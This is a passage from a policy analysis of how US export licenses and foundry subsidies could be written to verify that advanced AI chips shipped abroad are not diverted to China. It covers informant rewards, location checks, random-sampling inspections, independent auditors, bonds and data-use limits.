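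That calculation applies to companies with something to lose in the United States. A shell company in Southeast Asia can close before it pays a penalty, so prosecutors have to pursue the people behind it, and one of the three men in the Super Micro case is still at large. Large suppliers are easier to reach, but the government usually has to show what they knew before it can bring a criminal case. If Nvidia had allowed evasion, which it denies, legal consequences would follow, Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations said in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026). Huang's public claim that Nvidia did not know is therefore also a legal defense. A duty to inspect would weaken that defense, because a supplier that failed to inspect would have broken a condition whether or not it knew of any smuggling.

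### Rewards for informants

Large smuggling schemes need many people to repackage the servers, swap the labels and book the trucks, and any of them could tell BIS more than it would learn from a site visit. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed unanimously in May 2026 and sent to the House, would pay for that information.

Under the bill, an informant whose original information led to a fine would receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. For a fine as large as Applied Materials' fine, that would be $25 million to $76 million. BIS would have to set up a secure reporting platform, open a formal investigation of credible reports within 60 days and update informants every 30 days. The bill would also protect informants from retaliation and keep their identities confidential. It is modeled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's program for reporting financial fraud.

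A warehouse worker in Malaysia might be the ideal informant in a case like Super Micro's, because the person who unpacked the replicas would recognize them even if an auditor didn't. But the bill provides no new money, so fines would have to cover both the rewards and the program's running costs, and BIS would have to meet the 60-day deadline with its existing staff. Since informants share only in fines that the government collects, the program would work better against established companies than against shell companies with nothing left to seize.

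## How would a condition be written so that it can be checked and enforced?

Suppose an American server maker asks BIS for a license to ship 10,000 Nvidia B300 chips, mounted in 1,250 servers, to a data center near Kuala Lumpur. A Malaysian cloud company would own the servers and rent out their computing power. At about $50,000 a chip, the order is worth about $500 million. Since November 2026, BIS has required a license for most such sales to Malaysia, so it can refuse this one or attach conditions. It wants the chips to stay in the data center, and it wants to limit how much of their computing power Chinese companies can rent.

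### Whom to bind

Nvidia often doesn't sell to the end user, which gives smugglers an opportunity at each resale, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026).

BIS could bind Nvidia, which knows every chip's identity and writes its firmware, but Nvidia may never have dealt with the Malaysian company. The server maker knows the buyer and is within reach of American courts, but it earns money from the sale, and prosecutors allege that a co-founder of Super Micro helped divert the company's servers. The operator has the chips in its building, but all its assets may be abroad.

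Each duty should probably go to the firm that holds the evidence. The server maker would hold the license and be responsible to BIS for the whole arrangement. Nvidia would supply a register of the 10,000 chip identities. The operator would sign an undertaking to admit inspectors and report its remote customers. BIS also has some direct authority over the operator. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule covers later changes in how a data center uses its chips, even if the owner took no part in the original export.

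The server maker would object to being held responsible for a foreign company's conduct. BIS could limit that liability for a server maker that reports problems promptly, much as the proposed federal purchasing rule protects contractors that report banned chips.

### A technology or a result

If BIS named signal timing as the required method, exporters would know what to install and inspectors what to look for. But BIS would have to amend the license whenever a better method appeared, and a data center that keeps its machines off the internet couldn't comply. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* cites these data centers as a reason to accept audits as well.

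A condition that requires a result lets the exporter choose the method. If the wording is vague, the exporter will choose the weakest method that fits it, so the condition needs to state the result in numbers. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, within about a month if the material is ready to use. BIS could require a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of 100 chips, or 1 percent of the order, within six months.

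The license could list the methods BIS currently accepts. Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues say a method should be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Of the five kinds they reviewed, only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. Video inspections and inventory software were among those that were not secure enough.

Signal timing can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not that it is in the right building. CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The method also can't identify who is using the chip, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes.

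The license therefore needs a separate limit on remote use. The November rule already sets a threshold of 12 million TPP for companies based in China and other embargoed countries. A B300 has a TPP of about 56,000, so the threshold equals about 214 chips, or 2 percent of the site. The operator could report each quarter how much computing power it rents to each customer and who owns that customer. An auditor would compare the reports with bills and login records.

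### When the duty starts

A condition can take effect in stages, so that it covers the first shipments and still gives engineers time to build stronger protections. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress takes this approach in a draft rule in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. Chips with location checks could qualify as secure 60 days after publication. Features that make a chip less useful after diversion, such as a revocable operating license, would count from 10 months after publication. Both kinds of feature would have to resist tampering or reveal it.

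For the Malaysian site, Nvidia would hand over the register before the first shipment, and location checks would begin when the operator switched the servers on. The chips would be unchecked in transit, so BIS could put seals on the crates and require a visit for any chip that hadn't responded to a location check within 60 days of export.

According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia's own requirement that foreign neoclouds run Fleet Intelligence came without a start date, a list of covered chips or a stated consequence for refusing.

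### What evidence is due, and how often

Burga's draft suggests monthly checks and says designers should focus on avoiding false negatives, in which a smuggled chip appears to be in place. That focus leads to more false alarms. If 0.5 percent of 10,000 chips are out of service in a typical month, 50 chips would not respond for innocent reasons.

The license should require an explanation, with evidence, for every chip that does not reply, within perhaps two weeks, rather than set a target share of replies. A chip under repair would need a service record. A dead chip would have to be returned to Nvidia or destroyed in front of a witness, since otherwise "broken" would become the standard excuse.

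### Calculating the inspection

Signed replies cost so little that the exporter can query all 10,000 chips every month. Visits take labor, so the inspector can check only a sample. If a share *f* of the chips is missing and the inspector checks *n* chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5 percent of the chips are gone, 59 random checks give about a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one is gone. If 1 percent are gone, the same chance takes about 299 checks. If only 10 chips are gone, it takes about 2,600 checks, or a quarter of the chips at the site, so sampling is a poor way to detect very small thefts.

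The inspector also has to draw the sample from the register, because a sample of 299 chips picked from the racks cannot include a missing one. Checking all eight chips in each chosen server would save time, but smugglers usually take whole servers, so checking 304 chips in 38 servers amounts to only 38 independent checks. If 1 percent of the servers were gone, the inspector would have about a 32 percent chance of noticing.

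At each chosen server, the inspector would disconnect the network cable, connect a laptop directly and ask the chip to sign a new random number. A replica would fail this test, and so would a relay to a chip in another country.

Several small visits work as well as one large one. If 1 percent of the chips are missing, a visit that checks 59 chips has a 45 percent chance of finding a missing one, and five such visits together have about a 95 percent chance. At ten minutes a server, each visit would take about ten hours.

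### Why nobody should know the date

In the formula, *f* is the share of chips missing on the day of the visit. An operator with enough warning can reduce *f* to zero by returning the missing chips, and P is then zero however many chips the inspector checks. One hundred chips fit in 13 servers, which could come back on a cargo flight and leave again after the inspection.

The IAEA normally gives a country a week's notice of a routine inspection, or at least 24 hours for places that hold plutonium or more highly enriched uranium. Its standard agreement also lets it make some routine inspections unannounced, at random. Under a stronger agreement that many countries have signed since 1997, inspectors already at a site can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice. Between inspections, the agency relies on seals and cameras.

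Data centers are staffed day and night, so two hours' notice seems workable for chip inspections. Consent is harder to get, because governments admit IAEA inspectors under a treaty, while a private auditor in Malaysia would need a contract with the operator and no objection from the government. The undertaking should therefore treat a refused visit as a breach in itself. Nvidia's staff were reportedly refused a visit at Megaspeed and had no license term to invoke.

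A license can combine random visits with visits triggered by warnings. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes the same structure in the nuclear test ban treaty, which has not entered into force. Remote sensors would detect a suspicious event, and inspectors could then go to the site. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using signal timing as the first check on chips and following up anomalies by video or in person. The license should still require some random visits, because a smuggler who learned to forge a chip's replies would never trigger a warning.

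### Who inspects, and who pays

BIS has too few people to do this itself. Salehi's *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* reports that the Commerce Department's inspector general found BIS was not effectively monitoring certain checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong.

*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, by Grunewald and Onni Aarne of IAPS, proposes that importers hire BIS-accredited private auditors. BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalize an auditor that didn't carry it out. Running the program would take 6 to 14 BIS employees. Grunewald and Aarne estimate that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, at a cost of about $2.5 million a year.

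The Malaysian site's proportional share would be eight visits a year for $25,000, or about $3,000 a visit. That seems low for ten hours of skilled work plus travel, but even at ten times the price, a year of visits would cost 0.05 percent of the chips' value. CSET found signal timing cheaper still. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did.

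A larger problem is that auditors have a reason to please the operator that chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this in a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

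BIS could copy this by assigning accredited auditors at random. Exporters would pay into a privately managed pool, because the law bars BIS from charging license fees.

### What happens on a breach

The license should scale the response to the severity of the breach. A late report would lead to a warning and a deadline. If more than a few chips stopped responding without explanation, an inspector would visit. A refused visit or the loss of 100 chips would stop all further deliveries.

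Stopping deliveries hurts a buyer only if it is still waiting for some, so BIS could split the order into four lots of 2,500 and release each one after the previous lot had passed an inspection. A front company could then steal at most a quarter of the order before anyone checked. But the operator would have a half-empty building for months. After the last lot, BIS could still threaten to bar American firms from repairing the servers or updating their software.

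A deposit would penalize even companies that expect to disappear before they can be fined. The temporary import bond in American customs law is a model. An importer who brings goods in duty-free posts a bond, typically for twice the duty, and forfeits it if the goods don't leave on time. With a chip bond, the buyer would instead lose the money if the chips did leave. Published proposals for AI chips don't seem to include such a bond.

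Suppose the operator could make an extra $10,000 on each chip by reselling it in China, and inspections would catch it 95 percent of the time. Forfeiting about $10,500 per missing chip would cancel the expected profit. A bond covering one lot would be about $26 million, or 5 percent of the order's value, and an insurer could guarantee it for a yearly premium. The insurer would then have its own reason to find out who the buyer was. An operator that waited for all four lots before reselling could still gain more than it lost, but by then it would have a business to protect. An insurer's guarantee would also be legally safer than a cash payment to BIS, because the cash might count as a license fee.

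### Rewards for verified chips

BIS could also offer buyers something for accepting these terms, such as a faster decision. Burga proposed a larger quota for chips that BIS had certified as secure. A license exception let companies in many countries each import computing power equal to 1,700 H100s a year without a license. He wanted to cut that to 200 in places where smuggling was likely, but keep it at 1,700 for certified chips. The exporter would have to prove that the security features worked, for instance by paying outsiders to attack them. BIS would certify each model once instead of reviewing every shipment, and could revoke the certificate if someone defeated the protection.

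A smuggler needed six shell companies to collect 10,000 chips under the old quota and would need 50 under the lower one. Burga says a shell company can cost as little as a few thousand dollars, so this is still affordable, but 50 new companies ordering AI chips would be easier to notice. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai predicted that Washington would ask buyers seeking an exception to prove they were in business before October 2022, when the chip controls began, which would exclude most newly created shells.

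Burga argues that a general mandate could force companies to install features that don't work yet, while a reward lets them wait until the features work. He would still consider a mandate reasonable for location checks, which need only functions the chips already have. His precedent for a reward is a 2016 rule that exempted sensitive data from export restrictions if companies encrypted it well enough. All the large American cloud companies now offer storage that meets that standard. But they had customers who wanted secure storage anyway, whereas few data centers want their chips tracked.

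A reward also puts more chips at risk if the feature fails. Burga limits this risk by never raising the quota above its old level and by excluding China and Russia. The November rule has since rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including several license exceptions, and the one he wanted to amend seems to be among them. BIS would have to create a new exception, perhaps for small orders of verified chips. Companies can ask for one by commenting on the November rule until January 19, 2027.

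Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report of a similar private arrangement, in which cloud companies must join a monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

### Expiry dates, waivers and limits on the data

BIS licenses usually last four years, but that limits only when the exporter may ship. The duty to account for the chips needs its own end date. Without one, the operator would have to keep answering monthly checks on obsolete machines. If the duty ended too soon, the operator could move the chips freely while they were still valuable. The duty could last until five years after installation or until BIS stopped requiring a license to send that model to Malaysia, whichever came first.

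Some operators will need waivers, for instance because a customer insists on keeping its servers offline. A waiver should replace the missing check with another, such as twice as many visits, and expire within a year. Publishing waivers would discourage officials from granting them too freely. The export control act generally keeps license information confidential, but BIS could probably publish the number of waivers, the reasons and the expiry dates without naming anyone.

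The license should also restrict how the location data is used. According to the CAIS Action Fund, companies would hold this data under the Chip Security Act and tell the authorities only about credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That addresses the fear of government surveillance, but it lets a company with a commercial interest decide what is credible. An independent auditor could hold the records instead and send BIS only the identities of chips that had failed a check. The terms could bar Nvidia from using the data for sales and the government from using it for anything except export enforcement. They could also require the auditor to delete routine results after a year.

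### The same duty in a foundry's subsidy

A foundry can't promise that chips will stay in Malaysia, but it can promise to account for every chip it makes. Almost every term has to change as a result:

| | License for the Malaysian site | Award for a foundry |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Server maker, with an undertaking from the operator | Recipient and its corporate group |
| Required result | Detect the loss of 100 chips within six months | Record every advanced AI die as shipped, scrapped or in stock |
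| Evidence | Monthly signed replies and random visits | Production, scrap and shipping records |
| Start | Before the first shipment | At signing, or when the firm accepts an amendment |
| Breach | Next lot stops and the bond is forfeit | Commerce keeps part of the next payment |
| End | Five years, or when the model no longer needs a license | As long as the plant makes such chips |

The sampling formula still works, so an auditor would draw 299 dies at random from the foundry's shipping records and ask the packaging plants whether they had received them. The auditor would also have to check the scrap, because a die recorded as defective and then sold would never enter the register. The auditor could also compare totals. Each B300 contains two large processor dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 10,000 chips should account for 20,000 dies and 80,000 stacks. The auditor would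 see designers' confidential orders and have to promise not to reveal them.

The biggest difference is in payments, because the duty would continue after they end. Commerce could hold 5 percent of the grant in escrow and release part of it each year after a clean audit. For an award the size of TSMC's, that would be $330 million, or $33 million a year for a decade. That is a small sum for TSMC, so the holdback would work better as a penalty for careless record-keeping than as a deterrent to deliberate breach.

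Accurate records also wouldn't have exposed Sophgo's orders at TSMC, so the award would need a second term on vetting customers and their designs. Foundries already have a reason to do some of that vetting, because the November rule made it harder for them to treat a large chip from an unapproved designer as uncontrolled. The ways they can still do so depend on where the designer or its parent company is based.
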